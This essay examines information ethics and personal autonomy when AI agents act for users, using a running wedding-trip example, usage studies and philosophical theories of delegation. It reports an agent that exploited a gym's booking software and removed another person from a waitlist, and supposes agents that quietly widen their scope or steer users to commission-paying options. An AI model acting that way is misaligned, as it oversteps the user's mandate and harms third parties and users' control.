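# Information Ethics and Human Autonomy When AI Agents Act for People

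## What AI agents do for users, and two meanings of autonomy

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards that goal and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The person it acts for is the user, whom lawyers and economists would call the principal. Information ethics is the branch of ethics that studies how people create, share, control and use information. It applies to agents because software that books a trip or answers a letter has to use information about its user and share some of it with other people.

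A user who gives an agent a task also delegates some of the decisions the task involves. People have long delegated to secretaries, solicitors and travel agents without being thought to lose their autonomy, meaning control over their own lives. It is less clear whether the same holds when the delegate is a program that a company designs, hosts and updates. Some people think each delegated task transfers a little autonomy from people to machines. Others expect agents to increase people's autonomy by taking over chores and giving ordinary people the kind of help that once required staff.

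### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, the model only produces text, so developers add a surrounding program, the harness, which turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop of thinking, acting and observing, a scheme taken from an earlier design called ReAct. The agent interprets the request and makes a plan, then uses a tool to run a search, open a page or fill in a form. It reads the result, confirms or changes the plan, and repeats the loop until it reaches the goal or needs something from the user.

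In a web browser, the model receives a text version of the page, an image of it, or both, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents. In the text version, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, so the model only has to write an instruction such as "click 1582" and the harness performs the click. A model that works from the image gives screen coordinates instead.

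Yang and colleagues show the main steps of one run. A user asked for a return flight from Boston to San Diego to attend NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and preferred late-night direct flights at a low price. The request gave no dates. The agent wrote a three-item list, looked up the conference dates, entered them on a flight site, and filtered the results for direct flights, then for late departures, then by price. Few options remained, so it widened the dates and found that overnight flights a day earlier cost much less. It picked the cheapest outbound flight, moved on to the return leg, and presented its recommendations. The user had said nothing about leaving a day early; the agent made that small and probably welcome decision partway through a series of clicks.

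An assistant that only answers questions might have given similar advice, but it would have stopped there. The Indian Express observes in an article on consumers and agents that, with an assistant, the consumer decides whether to act on the answer. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, counting software as an agent if it can change things in the outside world as well as exchange information with it. By that test, software that can delete someone's email is an agent, but software that can only search the web is not.

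### The wedding trip

Suppose a woman gives an agent access to her inbox, calendar and payment card, and asks it to arrange her trip to a family wedding in June, with no further instructions. This set-up is now ordinary. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of economic decisions by personal agents, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already let users connect their inboxes, calendars and financial accounts, and that people delegate decisions ranging from booking travel to choosing insurance. To carry out her request, the agent has to settle at least the following.

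- Which messages to read. The date and venue are in the invitation. A search for "wedding" also turns up a long quarrel between her sister and their mother over the guest list, and a search for "June" turns up a letter from a clinic.
- When to travel. Her calendar shows a work meeting on the Friday afternoon, and the family is having dinner that evening.
- Which hotel to choose: the cheapest, the nearest to the venue, or the one where her relatives are staying. She may want to be near them. She may very much want not to be.
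- What to tell the hotel. It needs a name and a means of payment. The booking form also has a box for special requests, and the clinic's letter mentions a knee operation, which would be a reason to ask for a ground-floor room.
- What to pay. A non-refundable room costs less, and she has set no limit.
- What to write to her sister, who has asked whether she is coming, whether she is bringing her partner and whether she will give a speech.

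At each point the agent also has to choose whether to stop and ask her. She would be glad never to hear about most of this. But she would surely want to decide about the speech herself, even though for the agent it is one line in an email and easier to produce than the hotel booking.

### Mandate and permission

The agent's mandate is what the woman has authorised it to do, within the limits she stated and those anyone in her position would assume. Its permission is what it is technically able to do with the accounts and tools she has connected. Her mandate covers a trip to a wedding, but the permission extends to every message in her inbox and anything her card will buy. She never told the agent to leave the clinic's letter alone or to avoid the most expensive suite in town, but a human helper would have understood those limits without being told.

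The Indian Express reports a case that shows how far the two can differ. An Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, it exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had authorised the goal but not those means, and the person who lost the place had delegated nothing to anyone. No technical barrier prevented these actions, so the agent's permission, in the sense used here, covered all of them.

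Products differ in how much they let an agent do before the user can catch such a mismatch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which had approval steps for sensitive operations, with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet ran on its own once the user started it.

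### The shared word

Engineers would say that Comet had more autonomy than ChatGPT Agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines this machine autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. The paper treats autonomy as a decision for developers, separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools has less if it keeps asking for the user's opinion.

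People have personal autonomy when they govern their own lives by values and reasons they can endorse as their own. Philosophers have several theories of what that takes. Machine autonomy describes how long software runs before somebody intervenes, and does not imply this kind of self-government.

More autonomy for the agent need not mean less for the user, though using the same word for both can suggest that it does. In the wedding trip example, suppose the woman detests hotel websites and the agent books everything overnight within limits she would accept. Machine autonomy is high, but she has lost nothing she cares about and may have gained an evening. Now suppose the agent asks her to approve every step but shows her only three hotels, all of which pay its maker a commission. Machine autonomy is low, yet her choice is narrower than she knows. The agent's independence is therefore not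 enough to show that the user has lost autonomy, nor is her clicking "approve" enough to show that she has kept control.

Consumer research involves both meanings of autonomy. The Indian Express cites a guide to agent adoption by Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, and the AI researcher Thomas McKinlay, which draws on evidence that people are more willing to adopt agents with a moderate level of decision-making autonomy. Agents with too little seemed less useful, while those with too much reduced users' sense of freedom and control. This evidence relates machine autonomy to a feeling about personal autonomy. It is weaker evidence about personal autonomy itself than it looks, since a person can feel in charge of a choice that somebody else has arranged. In a 2021 paper, Puntoni and his co-authors argued that delegating to AI can feel like either empowerment or replacement.

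Informational autonomy is a person's control over information about themselves, together with their ability to get and check the information they act on.

### Where information ethics came from

Much of the vocabulary for discussing informational autonomy comes from information ethics, which began among librarians. They faced questions about the confidentiality of readers' records, censorship and the quality of sources well before most people had a computer. Around 1980 Barbara Kostrewski and Charles Oppenheim published an article on confidentiality, bias and quality control in information work. The American librarian Robert Hauptman used the term "information ethics" in his book *Ethical Challenges in Librarianship*, and in 1992 he founded a journal on the subject.

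Computer ethics developed at the same time, among philosophers, computer scientists and management scholars. Richard Mason, a management scholar, named four issues for an information age in a short 1986 article: privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. Privacy concerns what people must reveal about themselves to others, and under what safeguards. Accuracy concerns who answers for errors. Property concerns who owns information and the channels that carry it, and accessibility concerns what information a person has a right to obtain. Mason was thinking of company and government databases, but his list applies easily to the wedding trip. The knee operation is a matter of privacy. If the agent misreads the date on the invitation, somebody has to bear the cost. The company that hosts the agent may hold a record of the whole trip, and the woman may not be able to find out which hotels the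 agent discarded.

From the late 1990s the field became more philosophical. Rafael Capurro founded the International Center for Information Ethics in 1999, and in the same year Luciano Floridi set out a theory that extends moral concern to information itself. The German information scientist Rainer Kuhlen made informational autonomy a central value in his account.

### What people delegate now

The most detailed public evidence on personal use comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They counted a request as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email or a calendar. To see what people asked for, they used software to classify every agentic request from a random sample of 100,000 users of the agent.

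Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of these requests, learning and research 21%, media 16%, shopping 10% and travel just under 7%. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational, and the most common single task was help with course exercises. The breakdown within each category is more relevant to autonomy because it separates tasks that only involve looking from those that commit the user to something. One request can include several tasks, so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

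| Kind of request | Share that included searching | Share that included a committing step |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 9.5% (booking) |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 5.5% (booking) |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | 25.0% (booking) |
| Email | 49.1% | 9.6% (sending) |
| Social media and messaging | 49.5% | 20.7% (sending messages) |
| Job search and application | 57.1% | 65.7% (completing applications) |

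People seldom let the agent book their travel, but they were more willing to let it speak for them. Across the whole sample, requests to complete a job application outnumbered requests to book a flight or a room by about six to one. Searching also carries risk, because an agent that searches for lodging determines which few hotels, out of perhaps hundreds, its user will consider, even if she makes the booking herself.

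These figures describe the early users of one product, and five of the six authors work for the company that makes it. The typical respondent in a survey of such users was a man aged 35 or older with a full-time job in technology. The first people to get access made, on average, nine times as many agentic requests as those who joined in October. The study also leaves out private browsing and everyone who refused to let Perplexity retain their data for training, so it misses the people who guard their information most carefully. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how much people automate, since a user may hand one part of a job to the agent and do the rest alone.

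Newer data show agents running for much longer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions that began with nearly identical requests on two Perplexity products, a search product and an agent called Computer. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for the search product, and users' follow-up requests shifted towards checking and extending its work. Checking is easier in some fields than in others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, points out that Codex began in software development, where results are comparatively easy to verify. A programmer can run the code, but the woman going to the wedding has no similar way to test whether her hotel was the best one available.

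Few members of the general public use AI agents yet. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agents. Forty percent would hand over at least one task from a list, but no single task attracted more than about 12%, and willingness fell from 12% for booking a restaurant to 5% for buying a car. The survey comes from a public relations firm that sells advice on appearing in AI answers, which is a reason to treat the 40% figure with care. The decline with rising stakes is more credible, because earlier research summarised in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also found people less inclined to rely on AI for subjective or personally consequential tasks.

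Sellers see even less agent activity. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reported that, according to the three firms, agents had carried out only a handful of transactions in recent weeks, while people booked 320 million Uber rides in the week of Halloween alone. These counts may be too low, because a firm can count only the agents it recognises. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, for example, Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. But the gap is too wide for unrecognised agents to explain all of it.

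Puntoni expects adoption to be gradual, as companies build agents into products that people already use. Josh Miller, who runs the firm behind Dia, told WIRED that the browser's most popular feature is a personalised morning briefing. Users do not need to know that an agent powers it. Someone who reads the briefing each day is letting an agent help choose what they pay attention to, possibly without ever deciding to use one.

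## Personal autonomy, and when handing over a decision preserves it

Philosophers define personal autonomy in several ways, and whether people lose any of it by letting an agent choose their morning news depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own. The woman with a wedding to attend is a competent adult on any of these theories, so philosophers would disagree mostly about authenticity in her case, and about whether autonomy also depends on her circumstances.

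### What makes a decision someone's own

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known answer in 1971. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt's account relies on second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to actually move her to act. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he writes that people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with these volitions. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act, so his will is not free. A willing addict is glad of the craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever it took to get it back if a desire to abstain ever took over.

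Gerald Dworkin took a similar view in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He held that a person is autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them, and added that this identification must come about in a way that meets certain procedural constraints. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning among the things that would undermine it. On this approach, an autonomous person can hold any values, as long as they accept them on their own.

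In the wedding trip example, these theories matter most for the email to the sister. Suppose the woman has always said yes to her sister out of guilt, and wishes guilt had less control over her. An agent that learns from her old emails will learn to repeat this pattern and will agree to the speech. Its reply may be exactly what she would have typed, but on Frankfurt's account she would not endorse it, even if she had typed it herself.

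Critics ask why second-order desires deserve this authority. If guilt can distort what she does, an upbringing that taught her to give way can distort what she wants to want. Checking that second-order desire against a third-order one starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that "identify" is ambiguous. It can mean merely acknowledging a trait as one's own, in which case an addict could pass the test, or approving of the trait, in which case anyone with a fault she regrets fails it.

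Defenders of historical accounts try to avoid these problems by looking at how a person came to have her desires. In John Christman's version, a desire is roughly her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Say she prefers a particular hotel chain and wholeheartedly endorses that preference. That is enough for Frankfurt to count it as her own, but for Christman it matters whether the preference grew out of pleasant stays or out of two years in which her agent listed that chain first because the chain was paying for the placement.

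All these theories are mainly about the person's own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to idealize the self-sufficient man. Later writers reworked it as relational autonomy, which treats people as socially embedded and leaves room for depending on others. A woman is not less autonomous just because she always lets her sister find the hotel.

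The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who helped define this approach, distinguish procedural from substantive theories. On a procedural theory, any preference can be autonomous if the person has reflected on it in the right way. Substantive theories add requirements about values. Some hold that a preference for servitude can never be autonomous, while weaker ones require only that the person have an attitude such as self-respect.

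Relational theories also differ over whether good relationships merely help autonomy to develop or are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that they are part of it. In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) objects to theories that consider only what goes on inside a person's head. Oshana (2006) argues that command over one's motives is not enough for command over one's life, because a person also needs actual power and authority over the choices that shape that life. Suppose the woman's husband set up the agent, only he can change its settings, and she likes everything it books. Frankfurt could find nothing wrong with this. On Oshana's view, she lacks authority over her own travel, and if the arrangement covered enough of her life, she would not be autonomous, however pleased she was.

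### The claim that autonomy passes to the agent

Writers on AI sometimes describe autonomy as something that moves. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025), for example, describes a possible shift in autonomy from human decision-making to blind reliance on a machine-learning system's output. The same argument can be applied to AI agents.

1. The agent makes decisions that the user used to make.
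2. Making those decisions was an exercise of her autonomy.
3. So her autonomy falls as the agent's autonomy rises.

The premise that people used to make these decisions themselves is true less often than it seems. The woman never compared the cancellation terms of ninety hotels. A booking site's ranking largely determined her choice, as a travel agent would have if she had gone to one. Agents also make decisions that nobody made before. The Comet user who wanted a cheap flight to San Diego might never have thought to check the previous night's departures. But the premise clearly holds for the reply to the sister, and for whether to leave work early enough to make the family dinner.

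A person also probably does not exercise autonomy in every decision she makes for herself. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) note that Kant regarded even an arbitrary choice, made without considered reasons, as a form of heteronomy, or being governed by something other than oneself. By that standard, someone who clicks on the first hotel late at night just to be done with it would lose little autonomy by letting an AI agent choose.

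That standard is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that people acting on a whim often express what they care about most better than people who stop to reflect. The woman might pick a shabby seaside hotel in two seconds because she and her sister stayed there as children. An agent with no record of that holiday would probably reject the hotel because of its reviews.

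How much thought went into a choice is therefore a poor guide to what she loses by delegating it. How much the choice matters to her is a better one. In an example Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow from the philosopher Charles Taylor, hindering someone's religious practice is a grave matter, while a red light interferes with what a driver is doing but hardly affects his autonomy. Most of the wedding arrangements are as minor as the red light, but the speech is not. Laitinen and Sahlgren still give the premise some support, because they count exercising autonomy as part of autonomy itself. A person who can run her own life but never does is missing something, even if no single delegated booking was important.

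Even if both premises hold for a particular decision, the conclusion does not follow, because it treats human autonomy and machine autonomy as a single quantity divided between users and agents. Machine autonomy is what Laitinen and Sahlgren call functional autonomy, and bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners all have it. Human self-determination also requires weighing reasons and deciding which ends are worth pursuing. A robot that takes over the vacuuming from its owner does not gain that self-determination.

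Machine autonomy and personal autonomy can also vary separately, as they did in the wedding trip. Suppose two women have agents that each run for half an hour without interruption. One woman set her agent's limits herself, while the other's husband set her agent's limits and locked the settings. The agents have the same machine autonomy, but on Oshana's view the women differ in personal autonomy.

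The claim that a person's autonomy falls when she hands over a decision is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy, the standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few people may ever reach. Letting an agent book a hotel does not reduce a person's basic autonomy. The claim makes more sense if it refers to how far she governs a particular part of her life, such as her money or her family relationships.

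The worry is reasonable in that sense, because a user governs less of her life when an agent settles things that matter to her in ways she has not endorsed. But the software does not gain the self-government she loses. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that programmers supply a machine's fundamental ends, so any control she loses is more likely to go to the people who built the agent.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes a stronger argument, which does not depend on autonomy being transferred. Krook imagines a general AI, far more capable than people, that acts in humanity's interests. People then get worse results when they decide for themselves, so they do it less and less, and institutions come to resist human decisions because the AI's are quicker and better. Krook compares this to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot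 manage them, and argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. He recalls that American slave owners defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. Almost nobody now thinks that happiness, even if real, would have justified it.

The comparison with slavery shows that being content does not make a person autonomous, but it does not show that handing over decisions is a kind of captivity. A slave did not appoint his owner, and a person under conservatorship cannot simply dismiss the guardian, whereas a user can, in principle, dismiss an agent. In Krook's scenario, the user cannot leave in practice because of the assumption about institutions. Her formal right to switch the agent off is worth very little if a bank, an employer and a clinic all refuse to deal with anyone who decides for herself. Without that assumption, the same amount of delegation seems much less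 alarming.

### When delegating is an exercise of autonomy

People can also exercise their autonomy by handing decisions over. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that a person can autonomously consent to being guided by others. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues concede that no one has enough time to control every part of their life, and say the goal is for people to be able to decide when and in what form they give up autonomy. If Dworkin is right that autonomy places no limits on what a person may value, a person may value not having to think about which hotel to book.

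The traditional example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to let him go. When the singing starts he demands his release, and they tie him tighter. They override his desire at that moment to carry out the decision he made on reflection. In Frankfurt's terms, Ulysses has a strong first-order desire to go to the Sirens and a second-order volition that this desire should not win. A gambler could do something similar by telling an AI agent to block payments to betting sites until the end of the month, even if he later asks it to lift the block early.

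The example suggests three conditions that make delegation autonomous. Ulysses knows what he is giving up, approves of the arrangement, and gets his authority back once the ship has passed the island.

**Understanding.** A person can endorse only what she has some idea of. If the woman believes she has handed over only a hotel booking, but the agent is also answering her relatives, she has not endorsed the replies. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues use a well-known model of decision-making capacity that separates understanding the facts from appreciating their significance. The woman may know that the agent can read her inbox, because she read so on the screen, and still not think of the clinic's letter in it.

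**Endorsement.** She has to accept the arrangement as her own, without manipulation or pressure. Going along with a system is weak evidence of having endorsed it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe forced over-reliance, in which people lean on a system because they would otherwise face exclusion. Someone whose bank has closed its branches and its telephone line may understand her banking agent perfectly and still not have endorsed it. In passive over-reliance, people trust a system too much or are tired of managing everything. The paper cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted robots too much during an emergency evacuation.

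Handing over a decision preserves autonomy only if the person can later take it back, because people change and an agent can go on acting after they have changed. The person need not be able to cancel at every moment, as long as authority returns to her on terms she accepted when she could think clearly. Ulysses, tied to the mast, could not escape when he most wanted to, but he had set the length of his confinement himself and commanded the ship again afterwards.

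A strict proceduralist could reject this last condition, arguing that if somebody freely and knowingly hands over a choice for ever, the handover is autonomous whatever happens next. Christman distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns a particular choice or trait, from global autonomy, which concerns the person as a whole. A permanent handover could be locally autonomous and still leave the person no longer governing her own life. Anyone who cares about her life as well as the choice therefore has a reason to require that the handover be reversible.

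Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines a delegated agent as one that acts under a mandate the user can revoke. How long the software runs unattended does not affect this classification. The paper also distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down, which may be controlled by the company that operates it. This distinction is useful because a user may have one of these powers without the other. The paper is theoretical, was written at an AI firm, and reports no experiments.

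### Four cases

An executive whose secretary has run her diary for fifteen years may be unable to explain how he schedules her meetings, but she does not need to. She knows what kinds of decisions he makes, is glad that he makes them, and can overrule him. An agent could meet the conditions in the same way if it kept to matters she knew about and told her afterwards what it had done. However, she has had years to learn the secretary's habits, while a software company can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

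A surgeon's patient understands much less, but a person can delegate a method she does not understand as long as she understands the stakes. If the woman has the knee operation, she will not be able to judge where the incision should go. She can understand why the surgeon recommends operating, what might go wrong and whether she is likely to be dancing by June. Informed consent, which bioethicists base on respect for autonomy, is mainly about such reasons, risks and likely results. Under anaesthetic she cannot change her mind, but she will have agreed to that beforehand, much as Ulysses did.

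*The theory and practice of autonomy* (Dworkin, 2008; first published in 1988) discusses proxy consent, in which someone else consents on a patient's behalf. If the patient never chose the proxy, she has delegated nothing, and the proxy's authority has to rest on something other than her present autonomy.

The hardest case is a contented person who surrenders every choice. Feminist philosophers have argued for decades about one example, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, invites his friends and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Andrea Westlund points out that she may well count as autonomous on Frankfurt's theory, because she seems to embrace her role without ambivalence. Susan Babbitt replies that habitual servility leaves a person without the kind of self that could be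 autonomous. Khader (2020) observes that feminist theorists have different intuitions about such cases, which makes it hard to settle the dispute by analysing the concept of autonomy.

A theory that implies the wife is autonomous seems to miss what is wrong with her situation. But if a theory implies that she isn't, it may also imply that nobody who freely chooses a life under authority, such as a nun or a soldier, is autonomous. "Autonomous" then comes to mean "living in a way the theorist approves of". Some philosophers answer that a theory can include a few values that reasonable people of any outlook could accept. That would reduce the problem but not quite remove it.

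Suppose a man lets an agent choose his meals, his friends and his job, and says he has never been happier. He understands and endorses the arrangement and can cancel it whenever he likes, so he appears to have kept his autonomy. But cancelling is useful only to someone who can form a view different from the agent's. If he resembles the deferential wife in Hill's example, he has no such view and would not know what to do the next day. Being able to take decisions back therefore requires being able to make them, an ability that long reliance on an agent might weaken. If he reconsiders the arrangement from time to time and decides to keep it, he is closer to the nun, though the two cases could look the same to an observer for years.

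A different problem arises when an agent's scope grows unnoticed, because nobody decides to hand over the new tasks. After the wedding, the woman leaves the agent connected. It answers an aunt's harmless question about photographs, then starts replying to relatives in general. It renews her travel insurance. In September it turns down a cousin's invitation because her calendar is full that weekend. She could stop all of this with one click, but she cannot take back a decision she does not know about, and she never endorsed this one. Dias Ferreira warns that an agent which is always present can drift towards intrusion or surveillance if its mandate is not explicit.

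The agent acted on a guess about what she would have accepted, which differs from acting on her instructions even when the guess is right, and one wrong guess is enough to offend the cousin. Christman's test gives some support to the defense that she would have agreed if asked, since it allows for what a person would have accepted had she paid attention. Puntoni expects people to acquire agents gradually, through features of products they already own. If so, an agent acting on a guess like this is the case ordinary users are most likely to meet.

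### How agents could enlarge autonomy

The conditions explain how people can delegate decisions without losing autonomy. Supporters of agents often also want to claim that agents give people more control over their lives. This argument is strongest where people already lack control for reasons unrelated to their values.

The simplest way that handing over a decision can preserve autonomy is by saving time. Someone who works two jobs may have firm views about her children's schooling but no time to read about the schools. If an agent renews her insurance and looks for a plumber, she has more time for the decisions she cares about. Wealthier people have long employed staff for this kind of help.

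Disability makes the case stronger. A blind man who knows where he wants to go may be unable to use a badly designed booking site, and may have to ask a relative to book for him and explain where he is going and why. An agent that operated the site for him would remove the barrier and might also spare him from involving the relative. People whose capacity to decide is itself reduced need something different. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that such people have a right to take part in governing their own lives. An agent would serve that right by putting a choice in simpler terms and waiting for an answer, but would work against it by making the choice for them.

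Bureaucracies often make people's entitlements hard to use. A tenant may have a right to a refund that is worth less than the afternoon it would take to claim it. An agent that finds the form, fills it in and sends the reminder lets her use that right. But if offices come to assume that every claimant has an agent, the forms may get longer, which would force people to rely too heavily on agents and leave those without one worse off than before.

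These benefits are the same whatever we call them, but theories differ on whether they are gains in autonomy. In the usual distinction, as given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, freedom concerns the ability to act, sometimes including the resources to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether the desires are one's own. By that definition, the blind traveller was already autonomous and has become freer. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat resources as preconditions of autonomy, so they would say that the agent supports it. Oshana's theory most readily counts the benefits as gains in autonomy, because it defines autonomy partly as actual power over one's life.

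The evidence for these benefits is much weaker than the argument for them. The Comet figures show that people do hand over form-filling, including job applications, and the later Perplexity study shows agents working alone for long stretches. Neither result shows what people did with the time they saved, or whether their lives went more as they wished. The applicants may have applied for jobs they would otherwise have had to pass up, or they may only have sent more applications to the same employers.

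According to The Indian Express's summary of a 2021 paper by Puntoni and his co-authors, delegation feels empowering when it helps people accomplish their goals, and feels like replacement when giving up the task diminishes their sense of autonomy or control. Which of these a person feels presumably depends partly on what the task means to them. A woman who dreads hotel websites may be delighted to have an agent use them for her, while her mother, who has proudly organised the family's trips for thirty years, may feel pushed out.

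Puntoni told the newspaper that willingness to delegate also depends on trust in the AI and on how competent it seems. He expects people to develop "calibrated trust" through experience, as some sceptics of self-driving taxis did after a ride. The guide to agent adoption that he wrote with McKinlay recommends letting users edit, pause, stop or reverse what an agent does. These controls help users take decisions back but do less to help them understand what the agent has done, since a user has to notice an action before she can reverse it.

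People can also misjudge how much control they have. Laitinen and Sahlgren exclude the sense of autonomy, which can be mistaken, from their analysis because it is a different property from autonomy. The mother who feels replaced may still be making every decision that matters to her, while the contented man feels fully in charge. Puntoni suggests, in what he calls a "very speculative" idea, that people may come to see agents as extensions of themselves, and so feel in control even of agents that work almost entirely alone. If he is right, such users would have little reason to check what their agents had started doing, and might be slow to notice that an agent's scope had grown.

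## Informational autonomy: control over information and access to it

Informational autonomy means both deciding who learns what about oneself and being able to find, understand and check the information one acts on. A woman loses some of both if her AI agent turns down a cousin's invitation without telling her about it and gives her full calendar as the reason.

A person can find information without understanding it, or understand it without being able to check it. The woman may read a hotel's cancellation terms and not understand them, or understand them and still have no idea whether the hotel keeps to them. Nobody checks everything, so it is enough that she could check what matters to her with reasonable effort, or get someone independent to do it. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* names understanding as one of three preconditions of autonomy on which theorists largely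 agree, and notes that AI systems can increase it by gathering and summarising information, or reduce it through invented facts and opacity.

Some of the information a person needs is about herself. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* holds that autonomous people need a reasonable knowledge of their own behaviour, feelings and weaknesses, and that information about their health should suit their cognitive abilities. The clinic's letter therefore involves both control and access, because the woman may want to keep it from the hotel and needs to be able to understand it herself.

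### Privacy, data ownership and epistemic autonomy

Many writers define privacy as control over personal information, which makes it the same as the first side of informational autonomy. According to Graef, Petročnik and Tombal (2023), EU data protection law rests on a right to such control, and they cite Alan Westin's 1967 work for the idea. In everyday speech, though, people have privacy when others know little about them. Suppose the husband who locked the agent's settings has also told it to send nothing about his wife to anyone. Nobody learns of her knee operation, so she still has privacy in the everyday sense. But she can't have the agent ask for a ground-floor room, because her husband has decided for her who may know. Luciano Floridi instead connects privacy with personal identity, and Helen Nissenbaum connects it with the norms of the setting the information came from.

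Data ownership is a claim to data as property. The clinic may own the file that holds the woman's medical record, while she has a right to read it and a say in who else does. This gives her considerable informational autonomy over a file she does not own. By contrast, Peschl and his co-authors describe business models that treat users' personal data as a resource the company owns and controls. Making users the owners would not necessarily help them, since an owner can sign her data away in one click and have no say over it afterwards.

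Epistemic autonomy means forming one's own beliefs by weighing reasons instead of adopting someone else's opinion. Suppose the agent shows the woman three hotels that all pay its maker a commission. She compares them carefully, ignores her husband's advice and concludes that the second is best. She has exercised epistemic autonomy because the reasoning is hers, but she lacks informational autonomy because she could not tell from the list what it left out. (A demanding theory of epistemic autonomy might also require decent sources, and would then deny that she has either.) The reverse is at least as common, as when a man who owns good reference books believes whatever his brother says.

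### The census judgment

The legal history of the first side, control over information, begins in West Germany. Parliament ordered a census for spring 1983, with questions about people's homes and jobs, and allowed officials to compare the answers with local population registers. Citizens called for a boycott, and some brought constitutional complaints. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census shortly before it was due to start. On 15 December 1983, the court ruled that most of the questions were acceptable but struck down the comparison with the registers.

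The court derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. Kuhlen's essay *Macht Google autonom?* ("Does Google make us autonomous?", in Lehmann and Schetsche's *Die Google-Gesellschaft*, 2007) summarises it as each citizen's right to decide, in principle, about the collection, processing and passing on of data about them. Kuhlen adds that the court was then mainly concerned with excessive demands by the state.

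The court reasoned that a person decides how to behave partly by considering what the people around her know about her. If she cannot tell what they know, she cannot predict how they will respond and is less free to plan. Someone who suspects that officials record unusual behaviour and keep the records will try not to stand out. For example, a citizen who expects the authorities to register his presence at a meeting may stay at home, giving up a constitutional right even though nobody has taken it from him. In the court's view, this also harms the community, because a democracy needs citizens who act and take part on their own initiative.

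Kuhlen connects the judgment with a similar point by the philosopher Beate Rössler, that a person can control how she behaves towards others only if she knows what they know about her. The woman at the wedding would talk to her mother differently if she knew the agent's emails had revealed whose side she took in the quarrel over the guest list.

The court also held that no data is trivial under automated processing, because a harmless item can become revealing when combined with others. An agent with access to a person's inbox, calendar and payment card can easily combine data in this way. The court refused to treat the right as ownership. Information about a person also depicts the society she lives in, so she does not have absolute control over it. The legislature may restrict her right for an overriding public interest if the law is clear and proportionate.

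The court argued that uncertainty inhibits people, but this is a psychological claim, and the court did not measure it. Kuhlen's observations are hard to reconcile with it. He writes that web users suspect misuse of their data but that few of them seem troubled by it, and he describes their trust, or indifference, as boundless. A person can lack informational autonomy in either case. The citizen the court describes stays at home because he fears what others may know, while Kuhlen's user keeps searching but makes her plans with a mistaken idea of who knows what.

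### Kuhlen on assistants and trust

Kuhlen was mostly interested in access to information. He defines informational autonomy as every individual's right to carry out private, professional and public business with adequate information, and he presents this definition as a supplement to the court's.

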